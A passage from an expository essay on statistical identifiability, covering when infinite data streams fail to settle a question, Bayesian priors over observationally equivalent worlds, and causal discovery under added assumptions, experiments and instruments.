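where pₙ and qₙ are the densities under the two hypotheses. Hₙ is 1 if the densities are the same and smaller the less they overlap. Now multiply H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. If the infinite product is positive, the distributions of the whole record are mutually absolutely continuous. If it is zero, they are singular.

For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by d, the overlap is e^(−d²/8). The product over all readings is therefore

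exp(−(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)/8),

which is positive exactly when the squared differences have a finite sum. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* also gives a theorem by Shepp from 1965, which extends this test to other kinds of noise that meet a condition on their density.

The engineer's squared differences (1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on) add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. The product of the overlaps is about 0.81, so no method is consistent.

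The best test shows where the 26 percent comes from. The engineer gives each reading a weight equal to the signal's expected strength at that point, and computes

x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/3 + ….

Without a signal, this total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √1.645, or about 1.28. A signal raises the mean to 1.645 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The engineer reports a signal if the total is above the midpoint, 0.82. That is only 0.64 standard deviations from either mean, so the total falls on the wrong side with a probability of about 0.26 under either hypothesis. No other test has a lower error rate under both hypotheses.

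If the signal fades more slowly, with a mean of 1/√n at reading n, the squared differences are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the two distributions are mutually singular. The table gives the error rate of the best test for each signal.

| Readings | Signal of strength 1/n | Signal of strength 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 19.6% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 12.7% |
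| 1,000,000 | 26.1% | 2.9% |
| The whole record | 26.1% | 0% |

The first ten readings contain nearly all the information the record will ever provide about the faster-fading signal. The slower-fading one is detectable in principle, but the engineer needs about 1.4 billion readings to reduce the error rate to 1 percent.

### The drift of a random walk

An inquirer can also take infinitely many readings in a limited time. Suppose an investor follows a share for ten years and wants to know its average rate of growth. In a common model, the logarithm of the price is a continuous random walk with drift μ and volatility σ. Its change over t years is normally distributed with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t.

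The natural estimate of the drift is the total change divided by ten years. It uses only the first and last prices, so the prices in between don't affect it. Its standard error is σ/√10, which is about 0.063 a year if the volatility is 0.2. The investor estimates the volatility from the spread of the changes between successive readings, and more readings improve that estimate.

| Readings over ten years | Standard error of the drift | Standard error of the volatility |
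|---|---|---|
| 10 (yearly) | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 120 (monthly) | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| 2,500 (every trading day) | 0.063 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.00014 |

With a continuous record, the investor would know the volatility exactly but would know the drift no better than before. An estimated drift of 0.05, or roughly 5 percent a year, would be compatible with a true drift of either zero or 0.1.

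Kakutani's sum of squares explains the difference. Divide the ten years into n equal steps. Measured in standard deviations, a drift of μ shifts the change in each step by μ√(10/n)/σ. The square of this is 10μ²/(σ²n), and adding it up over n steps gives

10μ²/σ²,

whatever n is. Finer steps provide more observations, but each contains proportionately less information about the drift. For a drift of 0.05 and a volatility of 0.2 the sum is 0.625, and the best test of whether the drift is 0.05 or zero is wrong about 35 percent of the time. Volatility is different because the size of each change, relative to the length of the step, is just as informative about σ in a short step as in a long one.

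When random walks are recorded continuously over a fixed period, Girsanov's theorem implies that walks with the same volatility but different constant drifts have mutually absolutely continuous distributions, meaning that the distributions assign probability zero to the same events. *Distributional Compatibility for Change of Measures* (2017) notes that if the volatilities differ, the distributions are singular, meaning that each is concentrated on a set of records that has probability zero under the other.

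Researchers often model epidemics with random processes of this kind, so they face the same limit. Larédo and Tran (2020), in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community*, state that ever more frequent readings within a fixed period allow one to estimate only the parameters that govern the size of the random fluctuations. They describe how researchers can gain more information by observing for longer or by combining independent outbreaks in different places. The random part of an epidemic also becomes smaller relative to the whole as the population grows, so one outbreak in a very large city may be enough.

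The investor can improve the estimate only by waiting. Reducing the standard error of the drift estimate to 0.01 would take 400 years of prices, and few people would expect a company's growth rate to stay constant for that long.

### Ever denser measurements of a fixed region

Zhang's subject is geostatistics, which began with attempts to estimate how much ore a mine contains from samples taken at scattered points. A standard model says that the values at two points a distance h apart have a covariance of

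σ²e^(−αh),

where σ² is the variance at any one point and α determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose a surveyor keeps adding sampling points inside one field. Zhang proves that no method can consistently estimate σ² and α, although the surveyor can consistently estimate their product σ²α.

For example, one field might have σ² = 1 and α = 2, and another σ² = 2 and α = 1. The average squared difference between two points is 2σ²(1 − e^(−αh)), where h is the distance between them. For points 0.01 apart, this is 0.0396 in the first field and 0.0398 in the second. For points 1 apart, it is 1.73 and 2.53. Only points far apart clearly distinguish the fields, and a bounded field has room for only a few widely separated points. Extra sampling points mostly add close pairs, which provide little information beyond the product σ²α. The surveyor could estimate both parameters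 if the survey area could keep growing.

Zhang's result covers the wider Matérn family of covariance functions in one, two or three dimensions. *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in ℝ^4* (Pillai, 2026) explains what happens in higher dimensions. One can describe a random field as a sum of waves of different frequencies. When two fields share the same estimable product, the strengths of their waves at a high frequency k differ by a fraction proportional to 1/k², and the square of that fraction is proportional to 1/k⁴. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies near k is proportional to k^(d−1), so their squared differences add up to an amount proportional to k^(d−5).

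In three dimensions the contributions shrink like 1/k² and have a finite sum, as with the engineer's faster-fading signal. In four they shrink like 1/k, so the sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically, as with the slower-fading signal. Anderes had shown that the distributions are singular in more than four dimensions, and Pillai settled the open question of exactly four by proving that they are singular there too.

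A surveyor who only wants to fill in the map between the sampling points may not need the separate parameters. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two distributions are mutually absolutely continuous, their predictions about the rest of the data stream almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. The two fields above therefore lead to nearly the same map once there are enough samples. Zhang points out that, as a result, predicting held-out samples is not an effective way to detect that a model's parameters are wrong.

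The agreement covers only further observations in the same stream, which for the investor are more prices from the same ten years. A drift of 0.05 and a drift of zero lead to almost the same guesses about unrecorded prices between two recorded ones. But the typical price at the end of the next ten years is about 65 percent higher with a drift of 0.05 than with a drift of zero.

### A choice made only once

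The receiver and the share price yield too little information because each new reading adds less than the one before. A record can also be uninformative because the relevant event happened only once. Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin, one with a bias of 0.3 and the other with a bias of 0.7. Somebody draws one coin at random and tosses it forever. The inquirer knows all this and wants to know whether the chance of drawing a 0.3 coin is 50 percent or 90 percent.

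The two hypotheses give different probabilities to the data from the first toss on. The chance that it lands heads is 0.5 under the first and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 under the second. The tosses soon reveal which kind of coin is in use, but they reveal nothing else about the draw. If it is a 0.3 coin, the likelihood ratio of the 90 percent hypothesis to the 50 percent hypothesis approaches

0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

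For a 0.7 coin, the ratio approaches 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For a 0.3 coin, it approaches 1.8, and it gets close quickly. It is 1.75 after 10 tosses with 3 heads, and 1.8 to many decimal places after 100 tosses with 30 heads. Later tosses barely change it.

The whole infinite record gives the same information as one look at the coin's label. The best test with equal error rates under both hypotheses is therefore wrong about 36 percent of the time. It answers "50 percent" for a 0.7 coin, and for a 0.3 coin it answers "90 percent" with probability 5/7 and "50 percent" otherwise.

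Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows how general this situation is. If the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability, the infinite sequence behaves as if chance first selected a distribution and then drew every observation from it independently. *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) states that estimating the probabilities behind that first selection requires several copies of the sequence. In the example, this means drawing more coins, because even a trillion tosses of one coin cannot settle which hypothesis is true. The inquirer could draw a coin, toss it once, return it to the bag, and repeat this 1,000 times. About 500 heads would support the 50 percent hypothesis and about 340 the 90 percent hypothesis, and the inquirer would be extremely unlikely to confuse the two.

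### Learning some distribution or the right one

In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) ask whether a learner could work out from a single stream which probabilities produced it. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and a program can list the candidates, an algorithm almost surely identifies the true distribution after finitely many observations. If the observations may depend on each other, the algorithm only finds a distribution for which the stream is *typical*, which may not be the one that produced it.

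Per Martin-Löf defined a typical stream as one that passes every computable test of randomness for a distribution. An equivalent definition uses the length of computer programs. For a distribution μ, a stream x₁, x₂, x₃, … is typical if

log₂(1/μ(x₁…xₙ)) − K(x₁…xₙ)

stays below some fixed number for all n, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x₁…xₙ. For a fair coin, the first term is always n. The alternating stream 1010… is not typical for that coin, because a very short program can print a million alternating tosses, so the difference grows without limit. Almost every stream that a fair coin produces is typical for it.

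Suppose a 0.3 coin produces a typical stream of tosses. One hypothesis says the coin was certain to be a 0.3 coin. Compared with that hypothesis, the one that gave it a 50 percent chance of being a 0.3 coin raises the first term by about one bit in the long run, and the 90 percent hypothesis raises it by about 0.15 bits. These amounts don't grow with the number of tosses, so the stream is typical for all three hypotheses. A learner who names any of them has met the weaker goal, even though the hypotheses disagree about what was in the bag.

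The algorithm goes through a list in which every candidate appears infinitely often, and stops at the first position k where the candidate's difference always stays below k bits. Any candidate for which the stream is typical eventually appears at a high enough position to pass. But which candidate passes first depends on the order of the list.

Two distributions that share a typical stream can also make different predictions. Vitányi and Chater compare a source that always produces the letter a with one that has a one-half chance of producing only a's and otherwise switches to b after a fixed number of letters. An endless run of a's is typical for both. If the switch would come after a million letters, the first source is certain to produce another a at that point, while the second has a one-half chance of producing b. They conclude that there is in general no reliable predictor for dependent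 data. In this example, though, the sources disagree about only one letter. If that letter is b, the learner can reject the first source, and if it is a, the two sources make the same predictions from then on.

The stronger goal, always identifying the distribution that produced the stream, requires that no stream be typical for two of the candidates (Barmpalias, Fang and Stephan, 2018, *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications*). Coins with different biases meet this condition, but the hypotheses about the bag do not.

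Barmpalias and colleagues cite a proof that no program achieves even the weaker goal for the class of all computable distributions, or for the smaller class of coins with computable biases. They also show that removing candidates from the list can make learning harder. In a simplified version of their example, each of infinitely many pairs of streams, A and B, has three possible sources: one that always prints A, one that always prints B, and one that picks either with equal chance. A learner who sees A can answer "always A" and counts as successful even if the source picked at random. Now suppose that for each pair somebody removes either the random source or the other two, following an uncomputable pattern. The learner must name a source that is still on the list, and no program can always work out which one that is.

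## What prior probabilities contribute when the data cannot decide

A Bayesian inquirer assigns degrees of belief to the possible worlds instead of choosing one answer. If two worlds share a data stream, the inquirer can favour one over the other only to the extent that they favoured it before seeing any data.

### Odds that never move

Bayesians start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities that express how strongly they believe in each possible world before the data arrive. They then update by *conditionalization*, setting the probability of every refuted world to zero and multiplying the rest by a common factor so that the total is again one.

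Multiplying two numbers by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. If w₁ and w₂ have the same data stream, any data E from that stream fit both of them, so

P(w₁ | E) / P(w₂ | E) = P(w₁) / P(w₂).

The odds after the data (the *posterior odds*) therefore always equal the prior odds.

In the hard raven problem, suppose the inquirer assigns probability 0.3 to the world where all ravens are black and 0.1 to the world where a white raven exists but is never seen. The other 0.6 goes to worlds where a nonblack raven eventually appears. Half of that 0.6 goes to the world where the first raven seen is nonblack, a quarter to the world where the second is the first nonblack one, an eighth to the world where the third is, and so on.

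| Black ravens seen so far | All ravens are black | A nonblack raven stays hidden forever | A nonblack raven will appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | less than 0.01 |

Belief in "all ravens are black" rises because each black raven rules out some of the worlds in the last column. It approaches only 0.75 because the two worlds that remain keep their prior odds of 3 to 1. Belief in the hidden raven also rises, from 0.1 toward 0.25. The inquirer ends up almost certain that every raven they see will be black, but only about 75% sure that all ravens are black.

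Lin calls a prior *inductive* if it strongly favours the all-black world over the hidden-raven world, *counterinductive* if it does the reverse, and *sceptical* if it treats them about equally. An inquirer who wants to end up 99 percent sure that all ravens are black must start with odds of 99 to 1. To approach certainty, the inquirer must give the hidden-raven world a probability of zero.

A prior can rule out hidden ravens without mentioning them. Lin constructs one that gives Yes and No equal probability and, if the answer is No, gives each observation a one-third chance of being a nonblack raven. After ten observations without a nonblack raven, the probability of Yes is 0.98, and it approaches one as such observations continue. But this prior assigns zero probability to a nonblack raven staying out of sight forever.

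### Two people who use the same scale

When hypotheses assign probabilities to the data, a Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability (or density) it assigns, then rescales. Observationally equivalent hypotheses assign the same probabilities, so updating doesn't change the odds between them.

The scale in the earlier example adds an unknown error a to every reading. Ana and Ben both expect a suitcase to weigh 20 kilograms, and b is the difference between its true weight and 20. After a very large number of readings, which average 25 kilograms, they know that a + b is 5.

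Ana started with independent normal priors for a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Ben had the same prior for a, but was less sure about the suitcase and gave b a variance of 9. If the prior variances are A for the error and B for b, belief about a settles at

mean = 5A/(A + B), variance = AB/(A + B).

For Ana, this is a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, and for Ben, a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.9. Ana is equally unsure about the scale and the suitcase, so she splits the 5 kilograms equally between them. Ben attributes nine tenths of it to the suitcase. Ana's best estimate of the suitcase's weight is therefore 22.5 kilograms, and Ben's is 24.5.

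The readings changed both people's beliefs, but further readings won't bring them closer. They began with the same belief about the scale, each giving a 7 percent probability to an error above 1.5 kilograms. That probability is now 92 percent for Ana and 15 percent for Ben. Their different beliefs about the suitcase led them to draw different conclusions about the scale from the same readings.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the general rule. If the unknowns are divided into φ, which determines the distribution of the data, and λ, which does not affect that distribution once φ is given, then no data can change the distribution of λ given φ. Here φ is a + b and λ is a. Ana's and Ben's overall beliefs about a can still change, because once they learn the sum, they each use their prior beliefs about a given that sum.

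Such a change can make an estimate worse. Suppose the scale is accurate and the suitcase weighs 25 kilograms. Ana's original estimate of zero error was right, and the readings moved it to 2.5 kilograms. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian-Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) shows more generally that an estimate of a non-identifiable parameter can be worse after the data than before, even as the sample grows.

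The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) cite as an example of the controversy over the subject. Lindley was right that the calculation still works. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that a prior whose probabilities add up to one always leads to a posterior. But Ana and Ben can't learn from the calculation which of them is closer to the truth. Ben could make the suitcase's weight learnable by becoming certain in advance that the scale's error is zero, but Florens and Simoni call identification by such a prior "completely artificial".

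### How belief in an untestable assumption can change

Data cannot change the odds between two equivalent worlds, but they may change the odds between two broader hypotheses, because each covers many worlds. In Gustafson's example, an HIV survey of 787 people had 699 negative results, 52 positive and 36 missing. If the survey continued forever at the same rates, it would show only that between 6.6 and 11.2 percent of the population had HIV. Econometricians call such a range an *identified set*. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the posterior concentrates around this set as data accumulate, but the data give no information about where in the set the true value is.

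Researchers often assume that results are missing at random, meaning here that people with missing results are as likely to have HIV as the others. The estimated share of people with HIV is then 52 out of 751, or 6.9 percent. Researchers cannot test this assumption with surveys like this, because the missing results are never in the data. Yet in Gustafson's calculation, a researcher who starts by giving the assumption a probability of 0.5 ends up giving it 0.79.

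The change comes from what the two priors imply about how many results will be missing. If m is the long-run share of missing results, unlimited data multiply the odds in favour of the assumption by

1/(6m(1 − m)).

Gustafson's prior treats every value of m as equally likely with the assumption, and values near one half as most likely without it. Both priors look neutral, but a survey with few missing results fits the first one better. If both priors had given m the same distribution, the probability of the assumption would have stayed at 0.5. With these priors, unlimited data could not lower it below 0.4, even if the assumption were false.

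### What the convergence theorems require

Bayesians often reply to worries about priors by citing theorems about convergence to the truth. Joseph Doob proved one of the best known in 1949. Suppose the true parameter value is a random draw from the prior, and the observations are independent draws from the corresponding distribution. If the parameter is identifiable, the posterior almost surely concentrates around the true value.

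The proof in Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, shows where identifiability comes in. In outline:

1. As data accumulate, the probability of any hypothesis almost surely approaches its probability given the whole data stream.
2. By the strong law of large numbers, the whole stream almost surely reveals the distribution of the observations.
3. If the parameter is identifiable, this distribution determines its value. Given the whole stream, each hypothesis about the parameter therefore has a probability of one or zero.

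Line 1 doesn't need identifiability, and it applies to both the scale and the ravens. Ana's belief about a converges to a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. Belief in "all ravens are black" converges to 0.75, which is its probability given an endless stream of black ravens. Line 3 fails in both cases, so belief converges, but not to the truth.

In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) prove a theorem that doesn't require independent observations. An inquirer learns whether each sentence on an infinite list is true. The list must *separate* the worlds, meaning that for any two worlds, some sentence on the list is true in one and false in the other. Then the probability of every hypothesis in their language approaches one if it is true and zero if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero.

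In the hard raven problem, reports about the ravens the inquirer sees don't distinguish the world where all ravens are black from the one with a hidden white raven. The sentence "the raven behind you is white" would distinguish them, but the inquirer never gets to check it.

The theorem makes an exception for worlds with probability zero. An inquirer who gives the hidden raven no chance is certain in advance that they will reach the truth, but will become ever more confident in a falsehood if the raven exists. Gaifman and Snir acknowledge that their theorem offers only an "inner justification", since the prior determines which worlds are exceptions, and that it doesn't justify any particular prior.

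Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, objects that Bayesians must be confident of success on some questions where failure is typical. In Belot's examples, the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about the stream, so these are not cases where two worlds produce the same stream. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, responds to this kind of criticism with a theory that allows infinitely small probabilities, which lets an inquirer be suitably modest about reaching the truth. In the hard raven problem, ordinary probabilities are enough for modesty. The inquirer in the table gives a 40 percent probability to seeing only black ravens forever, and so to never becoming certain of the answer.

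### Agreement about the next reading

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem, which explains why two surveyors can end up with nearly the same map, doesn't require identifiability. It applies to Ana and Ben because their priors agree on which sets of data streams have probability zero. The resulting agreement extends to the entire future of the stream, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

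After many readings, both expect the next one to be about 25 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 1. They can agree about every later reading and still disagree about a, because the readings depend only on a + b.

Other theorems extend the agreement to hypotheses, but they assume that the data can distinguish the hypotheses, which is false here. Gaifman and Snir prove that two people whose priors rule out the same things will come to agree about every hypothesis in the language if the evidence separates the worlds. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about parameters, on the grounds that if both people's beliefs converge to the true value, they must also converge to each other. This argument assumes identifiability, without which Ana's and Ben's beliefs about the parameter *a* may not converge to its true value.

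### Where the prior odds might come from

If the data can't determine the odds between equivalent worlds, the inquirer needs some other basis for choosing those odds. Lin would judge priors by the worlds in which they lead to the truth, but Bayesians have more often appealed to personal judgement, neutrality or simplicity.

Subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability, though some add further conditions. Their view makes room for reasonable disagreement between scientists. They argue that anyone who breaks the laws can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a permanently hidden white raven obey the laws just as well as odds of 3 to 1 against it. Lin points out that subjective Bayesians must therefore permit counterinductive priors, which invites the familiar complaint that "anything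 goes". On many other questions they can reply that evidence will eventually correct an eccentric prior, but here it can't. Someone who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the raven can believe in it forever without making a mistake that a subjective Bayesian could identify.

Other philosophers hold that a given body of evidence supports only one reasonable degree of belief. Belot thinks the best motivation for this view is that a juror might hesitate to convict if another juror could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Objective Bayesians often look for the right prior by trying to make it neutral, or flat. Lin notes that in the hard raven problem, a simple version of this idea gives the two equivalent worlds equal probability. Belief in "all ravens are black" then never rises above 0.5, so the inquirer can never have good reason to accept it.

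Whether a prior is flat also depends on how the inquirer divides up the possibilities. If someone lists a hidden white raven, a hidden grey one and a hidden brown one as separate worlds, each as probable as the all-black world, their belief in the all-black world ends up at 0.25 instead. In the scale example, a uniform prior over all possible pairs of a and b gives no posterior for a, because once the sum is known, every point on an infinitely long line would have to be equally likely, and no probability distribution allows that.

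An objective Bayesian could give up a flat prior and maintain that reason favours the all-black world. This invites Frank Ramsey's objection to John Maynard Keynes's theory of logical probability, which Belot quotes. Ramsey could not perceive the relations of support that Keynes described, and suspected that others couldn't either, since they so rarely agreed about them. Reliability doesn't single out one answer either, because any method that succeeds in one of the two equivalent worlds fails in the other.

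A preference for simplicity avoids both the sceptical result and the complaint that anything goes. The all-black world has a shorter description than a world that adds a white raven and some reason why nobody ever meets it. Suppose the addition takes ten bits, and each extra bit halves a world's prior probability. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and belief in "all ravens are black" approaches 0.999.

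A preference for simplicity matters less when the rival hypotheses are different data streams. Belot observes that a Bayesian who gives each stream on a countable list a positive probability will become arbitrarily confident in the true one, much like someone who learns by enumeration. The data will therefore correct a preference for simple streams if the true one is complicated. In the hard raven problem, the preference determines the final answer, so the inquirer needs a reason other than observations of ravens to think that the world is simple in this respect.

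The length of a description also depends on the language. Translating between two programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most some fixed number of bits. The data eventually outweigh any such difference when rival hypotheses predict different streams. Here the hypotheses predict the same stream, so a language in which the hidden-raven world takes ten bits fewer to describe would reverse the odds permanently. Simplicity may not help Ana and Ben either, because an accurate scale with a 25-kilogram suitcase is about as simple as a scale that adds 5 kilograms to the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase.

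## Adding assumptions, changing the question or collecting other data

An inquirer who doesn't want the answer to rest on prior odds can switch to a different problem. Lin points out that changing the hypotheses, the evidence or the background assumptions is enough to do this. The new problem may be solvable even if the old one was not, but the change has a drawback.

### Three causal models with one distribution

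Suppose a researcher records how much people exercise (X) and how good their mood is (Y). On the scales used, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.8, and their joint distribution is normal. The researcher wants to know whether exercise affects mood. At least three models fit:

- Exercise affects mood. X has variance 1, and Y = 0.8X + N, where N is independent normal noise with variance 0.36.
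- Mood affects exercise. Y has variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + N, with the same kind of noise.
- Good health, U, affects both. X = U + H and Y = U + V, where U has variance 0.8 and the independent noise terms H and V each have variance 0.2.

In the first model, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. The other two models give the same variance and covariance, so all three are observationally equivalent, like the two markets with different supply and demand curves.

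In all three models, people who happen to have an exercise score of 2 have an average mood of 1.6. The models give different predictions for what would happen if somebody set the score to 2, because the intervention replaces whatever normally determines how much people exercise.

| Model | Average mood if exercise is set to 2 | Average exercise if mood is set to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise affects mood | 1.6 | 0 |
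| Mood affects exercise | 0 | 1.6 |
| Health affects both | 0 | 0 |

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe exercise needs to know which row is right.

### Assuming that the noise is not normal

The researcher might add assumptions that rule out all but one model. In *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) proved that the distribution determines the whole causal structure if effects are linear and never form a loop, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise terms, including the variation in the first cause, are independent and not normally distributed.

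To see why, suppose exercise really does affect mood, and Y = 0.8X + N as before. But now X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1.73 and 1.73, and N anywhere between −1.04 and 1.04. The variances and the covariance are unchanged.

The researcher tests both directions. If exercise affects mood, the part of mood that exercise doesn't explain, Y − 0.8X, should be independent of exercise. If mood affects exercise, X − 0.8Y should be independent of mood. Here are the values each remainder can take.

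| Value of the supposed cause | Y − 0.8X, with exercise as the cause | X − 0.8Y, with mood as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.04 to 1.04 | −1.30 to 1.30 |
| 1 | −1.04 to 1.04 | −0.85 to 0.93 |
| 1.7 | −1.04 to 1.04 | −0.53 to 0.37 |

The first remainder is just N, so its range never changes. The second has a narrower range when mood is high, because a very good mood requires both X and N to be near their maximum. The researcher can therefore reject the model in which mood is the cause.

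Correlations alone would not reveal this. Substituting for Y gives

X − 0.8Y = 0.36X − 0.8N,

which has zero covariance with Y, since 0.8 × 0.36 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0. But the remainder and Y both contain X and N. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Ni uses in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) to explain the result, two sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is normal. When X and N are normal, zero covariance does imply independence, so the reverse model fits too.

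In simulations with five variables, Shimizu and colleagues found 91 percent of the true effects with 1,000 observations and 97 percent with 10,000. But they generated the data to meet the assumptions. Real noise may be close to normal, and then a sample of realistic size gives little information about the direction of effects.

Other assumptions can determine the direction even when the noise is normal. One is that all the noise terms have the same variance. An effect then varies more than its cause, because it has its own noise as well as variation from the cause. Ni warns that this assumption depends on the units of measurement, and the original normal example shows how it can mislead. There the noise variances are 1 and 0.36, so neither direction meets the assumption. Multiplying every mood score by 5/3 gives the noise in mood a variance of 1 when exercise is the cause, so the assumption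 selects exercise as the cause. Multiplying the exercise scores by 5/3 instead leads to mood being selected, even though the people and their behaviour are the same in both cases.

### Hidden common causes and faithfulness

Researchers can rarely be sure they have measured every common cause. Genin's *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* gives an example in which hidden causes make even non-normal data ambiguous. In a version with exercise and mood, the researcher sees only X and Y, and the unobserved variables U, H and V are independent and not normal.

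- Model A: X = U + H and Y = U + V. Exercise has no effect on mood.
- Model B: X = U + H and Y = X − H + V. Each unit of exercise raises mood by one unit. H might be a physically demanding job, which increases exercise but also lowers mood directly.

Substituting for X in model B gives Y = U + H − H + V = U + V, the same as in model A. The models therefore produce the same scores for each person. But setting exercise to 2 gives an average mood of 0 in model A and 2 in model B.

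In model B, the job raises mood by one unit through exercise and lowers it by one unit directly. These effects cancel exactly, so job and mood are independent even though the job affects mood. The *faithfulness* assumption rules out such cancellations. Under this assumption, variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it.

Researchers who infer from an independence that there is no effect must assume faithfulness, or something like it. Some systems exist to make effects cancel, so exact cancellation is not always too unlikely to worry about. A good thermostat turns up the heating by just enough to offset cold weather, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor one. A researcher who assumed faithfulness might conclude that the weather has no effect on the house.

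Effects that nearly cancel are also a problem, because a finite sample may not reveal the small dependence that remains. A stronger version of faithfulness can exclude near-cancellation too, but Genin cites work in which Caroline Uhler and colleagues argue that this rules out a large set of models.

Identifiability also doesn't determine how reliable a method can be with finite data. In 2020 Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson studied the models of Shimizu and colleagues, with no hidden common causes. They proved that for any limit on the risk of error, such as 1 percent, some method converges to the right causal direction while always keeping its chance of giving the wrong one within that limit. The method gives no answer until the data are clear. As with slightly biased coins, no single sample size is enough for every effect.

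Genin then showed that this control over errors disappears once hidden common causes are possible. A model in which mood affects exercise can produce a distribution arbitrarily close to that of a model in which exercise affects mood.

| | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| With faithfulness | A method can converge to the right direction and limit the risk of announcing the wrong one | A method can converge to the right direction but cannot limit that risk |
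| Without faithfulness | The same | The distribution does not determine the direction |

When hidden common causes are possible, even the faithfulness assumption identifies only the causal direction, because models that have the same direction may still differ in how strong the effect is.

### Asking only which structures fit

A researcher with no reason to think the noise is non-normal could ask a less ambitious question. Suppose the data also include sleep, W, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with mood and 0.4 with exercise. The variables are jointly normal. Since 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.5, exercise and sleep are independent given mood. Among people with the same mood, knowing how much someone exercises gives no information about their sleep.

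Two causal structures are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences, including those that hold only given other variables. A *Markov equivalence class* contains all the structures equivalent to a given one. This section compares Ni's example, a chain of three variables, with the other ways to connect mood to both exercise and sleep.

| Structure | Exercise and sleep | Exercise and sleep among people with the same mood |
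|---|---|---|
| Exercise → mood → sleep | Dependent | Independent |
| Exercise ← mood ← sleep | Dependent | Independent |
| Exercise ← mood → sleep | Dependent | Independent |
| Exercise → mood ← sleep | Independent | Dependent |

The first three structures form one class, and the fourth forms its own. In general, two structures without circular effects are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *unshielded colliders*. An unshielded collider is a variable that two others affect, where neither of those two directly affects the other.

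Consistent methods for finding the class need assumptions of their own. The best known, the PC algorithm, assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Under those assumptions, the data on exercise, mood and sleep identify the class made up of the first three structures, but not which of the three is correct. Setting exercise to 2 would raise average sleep to 0.8 in the first structure and leave it at 0 in the other two, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to prescribe exercise.

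Sometimes the class does answer the original question. Suppose the researcher measures noise from neighbours instead of sleep, and finds it correlated with mood but not with exercise. If mood affected exercise, whatever connects noise with mood would also connect it with exercise, so under the same assumptions exercise must affect mood. If the researcher measures only exercise and mood, the class contains both directions, and the researcher can learn at most that one affects the other.

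### Experiments and instruments

The researcher can also collect data whose distribution differs between the models. An experiment on 100 volunteers can distinguish models that observing a million people could not. Suppose the researcher randomly assigns 50 of the volunteers to exercise at level 2 and the other 50 to exercise at level 0. If exercise affects mood, the groups' average moods should differ by 1.6, and otherwise they should be the same. The standard error of the difference is at most 0.2. A researcher who concludes that exercise affects mood if the difference is above 0.8 will be wrong less than once in 10,000 experiments.

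*Randomisation* works because a coin toss, rather than mood or health, determines how much each person exercises. *Statistical Decidability in Confounded, Linear Non-Gaussian Models* describes the usual defence of randomised trials, which also includes the claim that passive observation generally doesn't identify causal effects even without hidden common causes. Whether that claim is true depends on the background assumptions, and it is false for the non-normal models of Shimizu and colleagues.

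This experiment would not distinguish the model in which mood affects exercise from the one in which health affects both. To do that, the researcher would have to set people's moods, which is much harder. Many other experiments are unethical or impossible, and even a feasible one may change more than the researcher intends. For example, if a trainer supervises only the people who exercise, the trainer's company could improve their mood even if the exercise doesn't.

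When researchers cannot set X themselves, they may find an *instrument*, something that changes X, is unrelated to the hidden causes of Y, and affects Y only through X. Suppose a random half of a group gets a free gym pass, which raises their average exercise by 0.5 units. If each unit of exercise raises mood by 0.8, the pass raises average mood by 0.4, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 recovers the effect of exercise. If exercise has no effect on mood, the pass leaves average mood unchanged. This method works even if health affects both exercise and mood, because the passes were given out at random.

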